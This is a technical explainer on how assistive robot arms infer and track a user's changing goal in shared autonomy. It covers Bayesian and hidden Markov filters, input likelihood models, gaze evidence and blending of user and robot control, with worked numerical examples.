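# How assistive robots track a user's goal when it changes during a task

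## Sharing control with a robot that has to guess the goal

In shared autonomy, which some authors call shared control, a person and a computer steer one machine together. The person gives inputs through a joystick, a switch, an eye tracker or electrodes that pick up muscle or brain activity. The computer estimates from those inputs what the person is trying to do and adds motion of its own. Engineers have applied the idea to powered wheelchairs, prostheses, surgical robots, screen cursors and wheelchair-mounted robot arms for people with little use of their own arms. Unless someone tells the computer the goal, it has to guess, and people change their goals partway through a movement.

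### Seven motions and a three-way joystick

Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) report in their review, *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, that Kinova's Jaco is the most widely deployed wheelchair-mounted arm and that US state Medicaid programmes now reimburse it. The Jaco has six degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move: its hand can travel along three axes and turn about three. Opening and closing the gripper is a seventh. The joystick supplied with the arm has three degrees of freedom, since it tilts forwards and back, tilts left and right, and twists.

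Kinova's joystick can't control all of the arm's movements at once, so the user switches between control modes. The stick moves the hand through space in translation mode, turns it in wrist mode, and works the gripper in finger mode. Buttons on top of the stick change the mode, and a pattern of four lights shows which one is active. A two-axis joystick would need at least four modes for the same arm, and a sip-and-puff device, which the user operates by breathing through a tube, provides even less input.

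Changing modes is slow and tiring. In *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa had six able-bodied people dial 911, pour water from a pitcher and unscrew a jar with another Kinova arm. Participants spent an average of 17.4% of their working time changing modes, during which the arm stood still. Each change took one to three seconds, depending on the modes involved, and participants got no faster over half an hour and more than 100 changes each. Six able-bodied novices are a small, unrepresentative sample for a device meant for disabled people, but the researchers also interviewed three people who used a Jaco at home every day, and they had the same complaint. They said simple tasks such as eating took so many movements that they often gave up and let a caregiver do them.

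A robot that knew the user wanted the cup could move and turn its hand at the same time, and the user would only have to push roughly in the right direction.

### Why the user does not simply name the goal

Some systems avoid guessing by having the user name the goal, for example by tapping the cup on a screen or saying "cup". The user then has to give a new command each time the goal changes. Jain and Argall, in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, object that explicit commands can add to the user's mental load and make the cooperation less effective. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, grant that a graphical interface might let the user specify even the exact grasp, but they argue that prediction from motion is often faster and more natural, and that it lets users "easily change their mind".

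User preferences are less clear. Dragan and Srinivasa cite one experiment, on a hard motion-planning problem in simulation, in which people preferred to click on the goal and let the machine do the rest. In another, on grasping objects, people preferred manual control. Dragan and Srinivasa attribute the difference to automation saving a lot of time in the hard task and little in the easy one. Inferring the goal from motion is therefore a reasonable design choice that suits users who want to keep steering. A robot can also combine inference with asking, as does Casper, a recent system described in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026), which infers what the user wants, proposes a skill and waits for the user to confirm it.

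### From input to help, and round again

A goal is the end state the user currently wants, such as having the cup in the gripper. One goal can have several targets, each a different hand pose (position and orientation). For example, the gripper can grasp the cup by its handle or its rim.

A system that infers the user's goal runs a loop, either many times a second or once per key press. The user gives an input, and the system compares it with what a person heading for each candidate goal would probably have done. The system uses this comparison as evidence to update its belief, a set of probabilities, one for each candidate goal, that add up to 1. It then uses the belief to compute its help, and the arm moves. The user sees the robot hand's new position and gives the next input.

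The user reacts to where the arm has gone, so the robot's help at one step affects the evidence it gets at the next. The user also cannot see the robot's belief about the goal. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a user who wants a tissue and keeps working the joystick after the robot has correctly inferred this, because the robot's motion doesn't make its inference clear. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) reports a study in which the robot's inferred goal was shown or announced to 25 people. User and robot agreed on the goal more often, and the users had to make fewer corrections.

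In a small example of this loop, the hand is between two objects, A on the left and B on the right, and the user can push left or right. The robot's model gives a push toward an object a probability of 2/3 if that object is the goal and 1/3 if the other one is. The user pushes left toward A ten times, then switches to B and pushes right from the eleventh push on. This user never slips, but real joystick users do, and the 2-to-1 ratio allows for the possibility that a single push to the right is a twitch.

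At the start the system has no evidence favouring either object, so the belief is 1/2 for each. After the first push to the left it is 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, and after the second it is 4/5 and 1/5. Jain and Argall measure how settled a belief is by its confidence C, the probability of the most likely goal minus that of the second most likely. Here C rises from 0 to 1/3 and then to 3/5. This calculation assumes that the goal does not change between pushes, whereas Jain and Argall's filter allows for a change at every step.

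### Where a goal switch comes from

A goal switch is the moment when the user drops one goal and starts pursuing another. In the example, it happens between the tenth and eleventh pushes. A switch can have three different causes, and the amount of warning the system gets depends on the cause.

The user may simply reconsider. In Herlant and colleagues' household tasks, some participants changed their mind mid-motion about where to grasp an object, and said so aloud. Although they changed their target and not their goal, the robot faces much the same problem because it is now steering the hand to the wrong place. The user's earlier inputs may give no hint of such a change.

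Often, though, a user's goal changes because the task has moved to its next step, not because they have changed their mind. Someone who has just lifted a bottle to pour from it now wants it over the bowl, and then back on the table. These changes come in an order that a system can learn. Aarno and Kragic (2007), in *Motion Intention Recognition in Robot Assisted Applications*, built a model that uses this order. An operator divides recorded motions into subtasks by hand, and the model learns from these recordings which subtask tends to follow which.

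The robot's own motion can also lead the user to a different goal. If the arm drifts towards B while the user is undecided or only mildly prefers A, B becomes easier to take, and the user may settle for it. In an experiment with eight students, Dragan and Srinivasa noticed that some participants followed the arm while it was largely driving itself and did not realise that they had lost control. The arm was going where they wanted to go, so this is evidence that people can mistake the robot's control for their own, but not that their goal changed. A switch caused by the robot's motion would be a problem for any filter, because the user's later inputs would point to B and seem to confirm the guess that caused the switch.

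### From a belief to a motion

Most systems use a predict-then-act scheme. They wait until one goal is probable enough, then help only towards that goal, often more strongly as confidence in the prediction grows. The main alternative, hindsight optimization, helps from the start by weighing all the candidate goals at once.

Under predict-then-act the usual way to add the help is blending. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, developed the idea from their conference paper of the year before. The arm executes

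u = (1 − α) u_human + α u_robot,

where u_human is the velocity that the joystick commands, u_robot is the velocity that would take the hand to the predicted goal, and α, the arbitration weight, is the helper's share. At α = 0 the user drives alone, and at α = 1 the helper does.

Many older methods fit this form. A force field that pushes the arm away from obstacles is a blend with a constant α, and a robot that takes over the last few centimetres of a grasp is a blend in which α jumps from 0 to 1. Dragan and Srinivasa also proved that blending cannot leave the arm stuck where no input would move it, unless the robot exactly cancels every command the user gives, or takes full control and then stands still. The theorem guarantees only that some input will move the arm, and that input may not be the one that points where the user wants to go.

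How α should depend on confidence is as much a matter of judgement as of mathematics. Dragan and Srinivasa call a rule timid if it keeps α low even when the prediction is confident, and aggressive if it keeps α high even when the prediction is doubtful. They had eight students try one rule of each kind while reaching for one of two objects. From the completion times, they estimated that the aggressive rule was faster overall only if the robot was wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. That figure will not carry over to another arm, because the group was small and the experimenters arranged the errors. It is more generally true that wrong help can lose more time than correct help saves, and Jain and Argall similarly warn that help towards the wrong goal can be worse than no help.

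Jain and Argall's own rule is a moderately timid one. Up to C = 0.3 the helper does nothing. Above C = 0.9 it takes its largest share, α = 0.7, and between the two thresholds α rises in a straight line. The formula printed for the middle stretch is 0.7 C / 0.6, which would make α leap from 0 to 0.35 at the lower threshold and reach 1.05 at the upper one, more than full control. The continuous form that fits the stated limits is

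α = 0.7 (C − 0.3) / 0.6,

and the example with A and B uses that form. The table applies it to a user who pushes with full force towards B while the belief favours A, as happens just after the goal switch. It assumes that the helper commands the same speed towards A.

| Belief in A | Confidence C | Helper's share α | Resulting motion (1 = the user's full speed towards B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
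| 0.65 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.3 |
| 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.58 | −0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.4 |

With two goals, help begins once the belief in the leading goal passes 65%. At around 86% belief in A, pushing the stick to the right only stops the hand, and at higher beliefs the hand keeps moving towards A. The user can regain control only because each further push to the right lowers the belief in A, and α with it.

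### How the field got here

Machines have corrected operators' imprecise commands since at least 1963, when Goertz described manipulators for radioactive material that could turn a crank from rough inputs. Recognising what the operator is trying to do came later. An early tool for this was the hidden Markov model, which treats the intention as an unseen state that can change over time. Aarno and Kragic describe a model by Li and colleagues that estimated whether an operator tracing a curve was doing nothing, following the curve or leaving it, and turned a guiding force on or off to match. Aarno and Kragic's own model added the sequence of subtasks on top of such elementary motions. For wheelchairs, Demeester and colleagues proposed a Bayesian approach in 2008 that assigns probabilities to the plans the driver might have.

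Farhadi and colleagues sort today's methods of inference into three families: those that keep explicit probabilities over goals, those that train neural networks to map signals to intentions, and those that reason from a model of how people think or move. They see the field moving towards reinforcement learning, in which a single learned policy covers inference, arbitration and motion. Their example is ARAS, which Rabiee, a co-author of the review, built with colleagues. In tests with 23 people on a real arm, ARAS raised the success rate from 86% under manual control to 92.8%. In simulation, it succeeded in 99.8% of trials when the goal stayed fixed and in more than 96% when the simulated user changed goals partway. These results are encouraging, but the figures for changing goals come from simulated users, and Farhadi and colleagues were in part reporting on their own work.

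*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) still describes blending as the typical way to combine the helper's command with the user's. It divides the problem into listing the likely goals, inferring which one the user has, and turning that goal into motion. Developers have begun to list goals with vision-language models, which are trained on images and text together and can propose goals for objects that nobody entered in advance. However, *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* reports that their top-ranked intention often flips back and forth over time. A helper that acted on every flip would respond to goal switches the user never made.

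## Turning the user's inputs into evidence about the goal

In the example with objects A and B, a push towards the user's goal had a probability of 2/3 and a push away from it 1/3. A working system has to calculate such likelihoods for every candidate goal, wherever the hand is. To do this, it needs a model of how a person who wants a particular object would move the joystick, including any slips.

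### A user who mostly pushes the right way

Let Q_g(x, u) be the value of giving input u when the hand is at x and the goal is g. It measures how well things turn out if the user gives u now and acts as well as possible from then on. A perfect user would always give the input with the highest value. A noisily rational user, whom many papers call Boltzmann-rational, gives that input most often and gives worse ones exponentially less often:

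P(u | x, g) = exp(β Q_g(x, u)) / Σ_u′ exp(β Q_g(x, u′))

The sum runs over every input the user could have given, and dividing by it makes the probabilities of those inputs add up to 1 for each goal. Authors usually leave out the sum and write P(u | x, g) ∝ exp(β Q_g(x, u)).

One way to derive the exponential is to assume as little as possible about users. Suppose a designer knows only the average value, Q(u), of a user's inputs. Many distributions have that average, and the one that assumes the least beyond it is the one with the largest entropy, −Σ P log P. Maximising the entropy while holding the average fixed gives log P(u) = β Q(u) + constant, which is the formula above. The average determines β, which is larger for users whose inputs are better on average.

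The table shows the formula applied to A and B, where a push towards the goal counts as +1 and a push away counts as −1. A net push is one that no push in the opposite direction cancels.

| β | Probability that a push goes towards the goal | Net pushes that take the belief from 50% past 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | never |
| 0.045 | 0.52 | 25 |
| 0.35 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 1 |

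At β = 0, the model assumes the user pushes at random, so no input is evidence for any goal. As β approaches infinity, the model assumes the user never makes mistakes. In that limit, one accidental push to the right gives goal A, on the left, a likelihood of zero. If the filter also assumes a fixed goal, no number of later pushes to the left can raise A's probability above zero.

Jain and Argall fitted β to data from a pilot experiment, choosing the value that minimised the log-loss, a score that penalises confident wrong predictions most. They searched with simulated annealing, which tries random changes and sometimes accepts a worse value to avoid getting stuck, and found β = 0.045. They used this value for everybody and left tuning it to each user for later work.

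They computed Q without planning all the way to the goal, by taking the cosine of the angle between the user's command and the command an automatic controller would give for goal g. The cosine is 1 when the commands point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The printed formula, however, uses the arccosine, which is the angle itself and grows as the commands diverge. Although the paper calls Q a cost, inputs with a larger Q come out as more probable, so the formula taken literally would treat pushing away from the cup as evidence of wanting it. Using the cosine, or the angle with a minus sign, gives the intended behaviour.

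The fitted β means little outside that system, because it depends on the scale of Q. If Q is the cosine, a single observation can change the odds between two goals that lie in opposite directions by a factor of at most exp(0.09), or 1.09. If Q were minus the angle in degrees, a 90-degree difference would change the odds by a factor of 57 with the same β. β also depends on how often the system updates. If a user holds the stick in one direction for half a second, a filter that runs 50 times a second collects 25 observations from a single decision. A low fitted β may partly compensate for this repetition.

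### The same model written with costs

Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, start from costs, using a maximum-entropy model that Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. Each step towards a goal has a cost, the cost of a whole sequence of positions and inputs is the sum over its steps, and a sequence ξ has probability

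P(ξ | g) ∝ exp(−C_g(ξ)).

To turn this into the probability of a single input, the system has to sum over all the ways the sequence could continue. It cannot list them all, but because costs add up step by step it can work backwards from the end:

Q_g(x, u) = C_g(x, u) + E[V_g(x′)]

V_g(x) = softmin_u Q_g(x, u) = −log Σ_u exp(−Q_g(x, u))

Here x′ is the position after input u, and E is the average over where the hand might end up. Q is now a cost: the price of u plus the expected cost-to-go afterwards. V is the cost-to-go from x, with a soft minimum in place of the ordinary one. The soft minimum is always a little lower than the smallest Q, because the other inputs count too, and more so the closer they are to the best. The second line can be rearranged to exp(−V_g(x)) = Σ_u exp(−Q_g(x, u)), which is exactly the sum needed to normalise exp(−Q). So

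P(u | x, g) = exp(V_g(x) − Q_g(x, u)).

If a push to the left has a cost of 1 for someone who wants A and a push to the right has a cost of 1.693, then V is 0.595 and the probabilities of the two pushes are 0.67 and 0.33, the same as before. The sign in front of Q has flipped only because Q now measures how bad an action is instead of how good it is. β is no longer needed because doubling every cost sharpens the model just as doubling β would.

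Joysticks and arms move continuously, so the recursion is too slow to solve exactly. Javdani and colleagues followed Dragan and Srinivasa in replacing the soft minimum with the ordinary one, an approximation that assumes the cost has the same curvature everywhere around the best path. They also wrote the cost function by hand. Each step has a constant cost far from the target, and within a set radius the cost falls linearly to zero, because they had observed that users move fast at a distance and slow down to align the hand. The whole calculation runs 50 times a second.

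When a goal has several targets, the system takes one more soft minimum over them. A push towards the cup's handle and a push towards its rim then both count as evidence for the cup, and the system does not have to decide which grasp the user has in mind.

### Distance and joystick direction

The simplest evidence is distance. The nearer the robot's hand is to an object, the more likely it is that the user wants that object. The simpler of Jain and Argall's two filters uses only distance, with a likelihood proportional to exp(−κd), where d is the distance and κ is a constant. Distance is available even when the user gives no input, but it reflects the hand's position and only indirectly what the user wants now. If the user switches from A to B just before grasping A, the hand will still be close to A for a while.

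Joystick direction responds at once to a change of goal. When Jain and Argall used it alongside distance, their 12 able-bodied novices completed assisted tasks significantly faster than with distance alone. But raw joystick signals are jittery, so Jain and Argall average the observations over the last two seconds, which delays the evidence. Suppose the user has pushed left towards goal A for several seconds, then reverses and pushes right just as hard towards goal B. For the first second after the switch, most of the window still consists of pushes to the left, so the average keeps adding to the belief in A while the user is pushing towards B. The last of the pushes towards A leave the window two seconds after the switch.

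Even without any smoothing, joystick input doesn't always show which goal the user wants. *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation* (Aronson and Admoni, 2022) illustrates this with a point on a screen that has to reach one of two goals on the far right, one high and one low. At first the only useful motion is to the right, so the input doesn't distinguish the goals, but the helper doesn't need to know the goal yet. Close to the goals, the user must push up or down, which reveals the goal just when the helper needs it. An earlier guess would help only in between, where the best motion would be diagonal but the user still pushes straight to the right.

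For a noisily rational user this gap should stay small, because the more it matters which way the robot goes, the less likely the user is to push in an uninformative direction. Aronson and Admoni sketch a proof for two goals. With n possible inputs, the expected loss is at most

R_max / (1 + exp(R_min) / (n − 1)),

where R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest losses from a wrong action. The bound holds once R_min is large enough that the helper takes the best action whenever the user does. With five inputs and a loss of 5 for every wrong one, it comes to 0.13.

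The proof requires that the user can give any command the robot can execute, which modal control prevents. When the joystick is in translation mode, even a perfect user can move the hand forward but cannot show how it should turn.

### Eye movements

People usually look at what they are about to pick up before the hand moves, so gaze might fill that gap. Users can indicate the goal explicitly by looking at a target on purpose and confirming it. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) tested this in a simulated lunar task in virtual reality. Operators worked faster than with a joystick and reported less workload, but placed objects less precisely. Inferring the goal from the eye movements people make anyway is harder, and *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) lists timely and accurate estimates of intention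 among the field's remaining challenges.

Aronson, Almutlak and Admoni, in *Inferring Goals with Gaze during Teleoperated Manipulation*, measured how much these natural eye movements reveal about the user's goal. They used recordings of 24 people who said which of three marshmallows they wanted, then steered a Kinova Mico arm with a two-axis joystick to spear it. They kept the 64 successful trials in which the robot gave no help. Trials averaged about 60 fixations (periods when the eyes stay on one thing), and the researchers labelled each fixation by hand with the object or robot part the person was looking at. People mostly watched the robot, and only 16% of fixations were on a goal object. In six trials, none were.

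The system used the order and length of the fixations to pick the right marshmallow in 67.1% of trials. Counting glances at each marshmallow gave 57.8%, a predictor using the joystick gave 53.1%, and guessing would give 33%. Gaze accuracy was 59.4% on participants left out of the training data, which is probably closer to what a new user would get. Among trials that began with a wrong prediction and ended with the right one, the median gaze prediction stopped changing after 8.6% of the trial, compared with 45% for the joystick. Only nine joystick trials met that condition, so the size of the difference is uncertain. It makes sense that gaze settled earlier, though, because people spent the first half of a trial turning the fork to a spearing angle, which looks much the same for every marshmallow.

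The researchers trained a separate hidden Markov model for each marshmallow. Each model has three hidden states, which represent patterns of looking, such as watching the fork with occasional glances at the target, rather than goals. The goal enters only through the choice of model, and each model describes a whole trial with one goal. The calculation therefore doesn't allow for a switch from one marshmallow to another, whereas the hidden state in Jain and Argall's filter can change between goals. None of the three models was built to fit the sequence from a user who changes their mind halfway.

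Fuchs and Belardinelli (2021), in *Gaze-Based Intention Estimation for Shared Autonomy in Pick-and-Place Tasks*, use the same construction, with one model for each intention, but avoid the problem by scoring only the most recent gaze. Their users had to pick up one of three cylinders in simulation and put it down in one of three places. With a window of 0.9 seconds, the system identified the correct intention out of six in 78% of the cases where it made a prediction. Longer windows were less accurate because they included gaze from the previous action. Four people took part, including the researchers, so the result is a proof of concept. The trade-off resembles the one in Jain and Argall's moving average, since a shorter window discards evidence about the old goal sooner but leaves less evidence for each prediction.

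### Multiplying signals

Jain and Argall combine several signals by assuming conditional independence, meaning that for a given goal, knowing one signal tells the system nothing further about another. The likelihoods then multiply:

P(joystick, gaze | g) = P(joystick | g) × P(gaze | g)

If the joystick input favours goal A over goal B by 2 to 1 and gaze favours it by 4 to 1, together they favour it by 8 to 1, which raises the probability of A from 1/2 to 8/9. Aronson and Admoni multiply the beliefs computed from each input, instead of the likelihoods, and rescale the result. This is correct when all goals start out equally probable, as they assume. Otherwise the starting belief is counted twice, and the system has to divide it out once.

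Twelve people tried combining gaze with the joystick, steering a robot arm in the laboratory from home over a video link to grasp one of two cups. In the 47 trials that used both signals, gaze gave an early prediction in 21, a late one in 9 and none in 17. Trials with an early gaze prediction were significantly shorter than trials with the joystick alone and needed less input. But this comparison groups trials by how users behaved, and people who look at their cup early may differ in other ways, such as being more decided. Across all trials, adding gaze to the joystick brought no measurable improvement, and gaze alone did worse than either the joystick or the combination.

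Conditional independence fails when two signals are related other than through the goal. Distance and joystick direction are related this way because the joystick moves the hand, so the hand's nearness to A partly repeats the evidence from the pushes. If each push favors A by 2 to 1, counting it twice makes that 4 to 1, and after ten pushes the odds are about a million to one instead of about a thousand to one. The system becomes overconfident too early and gives stronger help as a result. After a goal switch, the two signals conflict because the joystick points to B while the hand is still next to A.

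Aronson and colleagues found no strong correlation between the trials in which gaze predicted the right marshmallow and those in which the joystick did, so it is sensible to fall back on one signal when the other fails. But this is little evidence of whether the two signals err independently from one moment to the next, which multiplying them at every step assumes.

### When the robot's own motion counts as evidence

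Many predictors estimate the user's goal from the path of the hand. Dragan and Srinivasa's predictor compares the route from the start to the goal through the hand's present position with the best direct route, and gives the goal a higher probability when the detour is smaller. It is fast because it needs only the start and the present position. It is sound as long as the user alone has moved the hand, but in shared autonomy the robot has moved it too.

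Suppose the user gives one push to the left and then lets go. The belief in A is 2/3, so the helper carries the hand three steps towards A. If the predictor treats each step as though the user had made it, at 2 to 1, the belief climbs to 4/5, 8/9 and then 16/17, or about 94%, even though the user pushed only once. Javdani and colleagues call this positive feedback, where the robot's own movements strengthen whatever belief it already had. The effect is especially harmful after a goal switch, when the robot is still heading for the old goal and counts its own progress as evidence for it.

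Their remedy is to score the user's inputs and leave the robot's out:

P(u_0, …, u_t | g) = P(u_0 | x_0, g) × … × P(u_t | x_t, g)

At each step, the formula scores only how sensible the user's input was from the hand's current position, regardless of how the hand got there.

The robot's own movements can still influence its belief about the user's goal. Javdani and colleagues' cost function gives resting close to A a low cost if the user wants A and a high cost if the user wants B, so the belief shifts towards A when the user gives no input there. That is reasonable if the user steered the hand to A, and much less so if the robot did. The joystick predictor in the marshmallow recordings avoids this by comparing each input with doing nothing. It uses exp(Q_g(x, u) − Q_g(x, 0)), where Q is again a value, so the belief doesn't change while the stick is at rest. Jain and Argall's distance term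 is more susceptible to the robot's influence because it counts the hand's nearness to an object at every step, whether the user or the robot moved the hand there.

Counting only the user's signals also doesn't help if those signals are reactions to the robot. In Aronson and Admoni's gaze-only condition, a stray glance at the wrong cup could send the arm towards it. To steer the arm away, the user had to watch both the arm and the wrong cup, and the system counted those looks as more evidence for that cup. Even full joystick input towards the other cup could not correct the mistake, because the predictor used only gaze. Participants compared the experience to holding "a slimy eel", and some gave up and took the cup the robot had chosen.

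### Inputs the user did not mean

So far the model assumes that the system measured the command the user meant to give. Many wheelchair users cannot rely on that. With a sip-and-puff device there are four signals, a hard or soft sip and a hard or soft puff. A user may forget which of them changes the mode, or give a soft puff that registers as a hard one. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, separate the two kinds of error:

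P(m | a) = Σ_i P(m | i) P(i | a)

Here a is the command the user wants, i is the breath they intend, and m is the breath the device measures. P(i | a) describes how well the user remembers the controls, and P(m | i) describes how accurately they produce the breath they intend. The researchers estimated both for each person, first by showing a command and asking for the matching breath, then by naming a breath and asking the person to produce it.

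Ten people then used a sip-and-puff device to steer a simulated robot along predetermined routes. When the system was confident that a breath was a mistake, it either blocked the command or replaced it with the one the user probably meant. Replacing commands gave the fastest trials, the most successes and the lowest reported workload. Blocking them was slower than giving no help, probably because it stopped users from sometimes reaching the right mode through two wrong mode changes in a row. Since the routes were fixed, the study shows that a system can recover the intended command when it can predict fairly well what should come next. This is harder when the goal is also uncertain, because a command to move right could be a mistake or a sign that the user has changed goals.

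A noisy interface weakens the evidence even when the system models the noise perfectly. Suppose the user in the A and B example, who pushes towards the goal two times out of three, has a device that reverses one push in five. The measured push then agrees with the goal only 60% of the time, so the likelihood ratio drops from 2 to 1.5. Because each push is weaker evidence and more pushes are misleading, the average gain in log-odds per push falls from 0.23 to 0.08, and the user needs nearly three times as many pushes to convey the same amount about the goal. If the system ignores the noise and keeps assuming a likelihood ratio of 2, it will react faster but be wrong more often than its confidence implies.

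Having few dimensions of control also reduces the evidence about the user's goal. In a pilot study, Gopinath and colleagues compared a joystick, a sip-and-puff device and a head array, which users work with head movements. When the researchers made the joystick and the head array map signals to commands the way the sip-and-puff device does, people performed worse with both, and the differences between the devices largely disappeared. The mapping seems to matter at least as much as the muscles involved. A user who can move only one axis at a time may spend many seconds on motions that every candidate goal requires, which don't help the system distinguish between the goals. Aronson and Admoni mention a system by Gopinath and Argall that gets evidence earlier by starting the joystick in a mode where the user's first push already depends on the goal.

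## Tracking a goal that can switch: the hidden Markov filter

The simplest way to build a belief about the user's goal is to multiply together the likelihoods of the inputs under each goal as they arrive. This is correct if the goal stays the same throughout the task. In the example with objects A and B, each push to the left favours A by 2 to 1, so ten of them give odds of 2^10, or 1024 to 1. If the user then changes to B, each push to the right halves the odds, so it takes ten to bring them back to even. After a hundred pushes towards A, it would take a hundred towards B to do the same.

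A hidden Markov filter allows the user's goal to switch between one input and the next. The goal is hidden because the system measures only the inputs. The process is Markov because the next goal depends only on the present one.

### The update in two steps

Let o_t be the observation at step t, for example a joystick direction, and let b_t(g) be the probability that the user wants goal g at step t, given every observation so far. The system already has the previous belief, b_{t−1}. Before it uses the new observation, it works out how probable each goal is now that the user has had a chance to switch:

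P(g_t = g | o_1, …, o_{t−1}) = Σ_g′ P(g | g′) b_{t−1}(g′)

P(g | g′) is the probability that a user who wanted g′ a step ago wants g now. The sum covers every way of coming to want g, which includes having wanted it all along. Bayes' rule then weighs the result by the likelihood of the new observation:

b_t(g) ∝ P(o_t | g) × Σ_g′ P(g | g′) b_{t−1}(g′)

Finally, the system rescales the values so they add up to 1. It can then discard the observation, because b_t holds everything the next update needs. A robot with four candidate goals stores four numbers, however long the task lasts.

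The derivation also assumes that, once the current goal is known, earlier observations don't help predict the new observation. This assumption holds less well when Jain and Argall average the joystick signal over two seconds, because neighbouring averages share almost all their data.

### The switching probability

Jain and Argall set all the transition probabilities P(g | g′) with a single number, the switching probability Δ. With n candidate goals, the user keeps the present goal with probability 1 − Δ and switches to each of the others with probability Δ/(n − 1). They set Δ = 0.1, so with four goals the user has a 90% chance of keeping the present goal and about a 3.3% chance of switching to each of the other three.

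At Δ = 0, the filter assumes that users never switch goals, so the sum has only one term and the update becomes the plain product of likelihoods that took ten pushes to undo. Many systems still work this way. The Bayesian module in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) multiplies a starting probability by the likelihood of every input since the start. On 194 held-out cursor paths with known goals, it identified the right goal 74.6% of the time after a quarter of the path and 98.7% of the time after three quarters. Using every input since the start suits paths that head for one goal throughout, but these figures are little guide to how the module would handle a user who turns back. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* describes standard predict-and-blend systems the same way, as fixing their goals at the start and then updating only with the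 likelihoods.

At Δ = (n − 1)/n, every goal has probability 1/n before each input, whatever the user did earlier, so the belief depends only on the latest input. For two goals this happens at Δ = 1/2, where the belief in A is 2/3 after any push to the left and 1/3 after any push to the right. Larger values of Δ make no sense for a person steering an arm. With two goals and Δ = 1, for example, the user would switch goals at every step, so a push towards A would be a reason to expect B next.

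Any Δ above zero also prevents one accidental push from permanently ruling out a goal, which can happen when the model assumes a perfectly rational user. With Δ = 0.1 and two goals, each goal has a probability of at least 0.1 when the next input arrives.

### Ten pushes left, then ten right

The table follows the user who pushes left ten times for A and then right for B. Its figures are calculated from the update rule and the assumed 2-to-1 likelihoods, not measured on a robot.

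| Push | Direction | Odds of A to B, Δ = 0 | Odds of A to B, Δ = 0.1 | Belief in A, Δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 2 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 2 | left | 4 | 3.5 | 0.78 |
| 5 | left | 32 | 7.8 | 0.89 |
| 10 | left | 1024 | 9.2 | 0.90 |
| 11 | right | 512 | 2.3 | 0.70 |
| 12 | right | 256 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| 13 | right | 128 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 15 | right | 32 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 20 | right | 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

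With Δ = 0.1, two contrary pushes are enough to make B slightly more probable than A. The reason is a ceiling on the odds. If the odds after the last push were O, then allowing for a switch turns them into

O′ = ((1 − Δ) O + Δ) / (Δ O + 1 − Δ).

O′ stays below (1 − Δ)/Δ however large O is, and this limit is 9 when Δ = 0.1. Even if the user certainly wanted A a moment ago, there is a one in ten chance that they have just changed to B, so the odds in favor of A before the next push are at most 9 to 1.

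The odds stay well below 9 before each push, because the probability of A never reaches 1. A push to the left doubles O′, so the odds stop growing when the switching step halves them. This happens when O = 2O′, or O² − 9O − 2 = 0, which gives O = 9.2. From then on, the switching step lowers the odds to 4.6 and each push to the left returns them to 9.2. The first push to the right halves 4.6 to 2.3, the switching step reduces that to 1.92, and the second push to the right halves it to 0.96. The result would be almost the same after a hundred pushes to the left, because the odds had already levelled off by the tenth.

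This responsiveness also makes the filter overreact when the contrary push is only a twitch. With Δ = 0, one stray push to the right after ten to the left leaves the odds at 512 to 1 in favor of A, and the belief in A hardly moves. With Δ = 0.1, the same push lowers the belief from 0.90 to 0.70, and the next push to the left raises it only to 0.79.

The ceiling also limits how much help the user can get. Jain and Argall's blending rule gives the helper its full share of control, α = 0.7, once confidence passes 0.9. In this example confidence never exceeds 0.80, so α never exceeds 0.59, even for a user who steers perfectly.

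### Forgetting at a controlled rate

Jain and Argall's transition rule does the same thing to every belief, and a little algebra shows what. Allowing for a switch changes the belief in goal g from b to

b′ = λ b + (1 − λ)/n, where λ = 1 − nΔ/(n − 1).

This is a weighted average of the old belief and a uniform distribution, which gives every goal probability 1/n. The weight on the old belief, λ, falls from 1 at Δ = 0, where the system keeps its belief unchanged, to 0 at Δ = (n − 1)/n, where it keeps none of it. For two goals and Δ = 0.1, λ is 0.8, so each step removes a fifth of the difference between the belief and the uniform distribution. Confidence is also multiplied by λ, because it is the difference between two beliefs and the constant added to each cancels.

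Losing a fixed fraction of the belief reduces high odds far more than low odds. Odds of 2 to 1 fall only to 1.7 to 1 at the next step, while odds of 1024 to 1 fall to 8.9 to 1. A system needs this when the user has spent a long time on the wrong object, because the odds for that object have grown high by then.

If the filter updates at fixed time steps and treats a resting joystick as no evidence, forgetting continues while the user rests. In the A and B example, confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.26 after five steps without input, which is below the threshold of 0.3 at which help stops. A designer can prevent this by updating the belief only when an input arrives, but a user who stops for several seconds may well be reconsidering the goal.

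How far the belief can rise depends on how much evidence each step adds and how much the filter discards. If Jain and Argall's Q is the cosine, one joystick observation changes the odds between opposite goals by a factor of at most 1.09. With two goals and Δ = 0.1, a user pushing straight at A would then raise the odds to no more than about 1.55 to 1, a confidence of 0.22. The joystick alone could never start the help, so the distance term in their filter would have to supply the remaining evidence.

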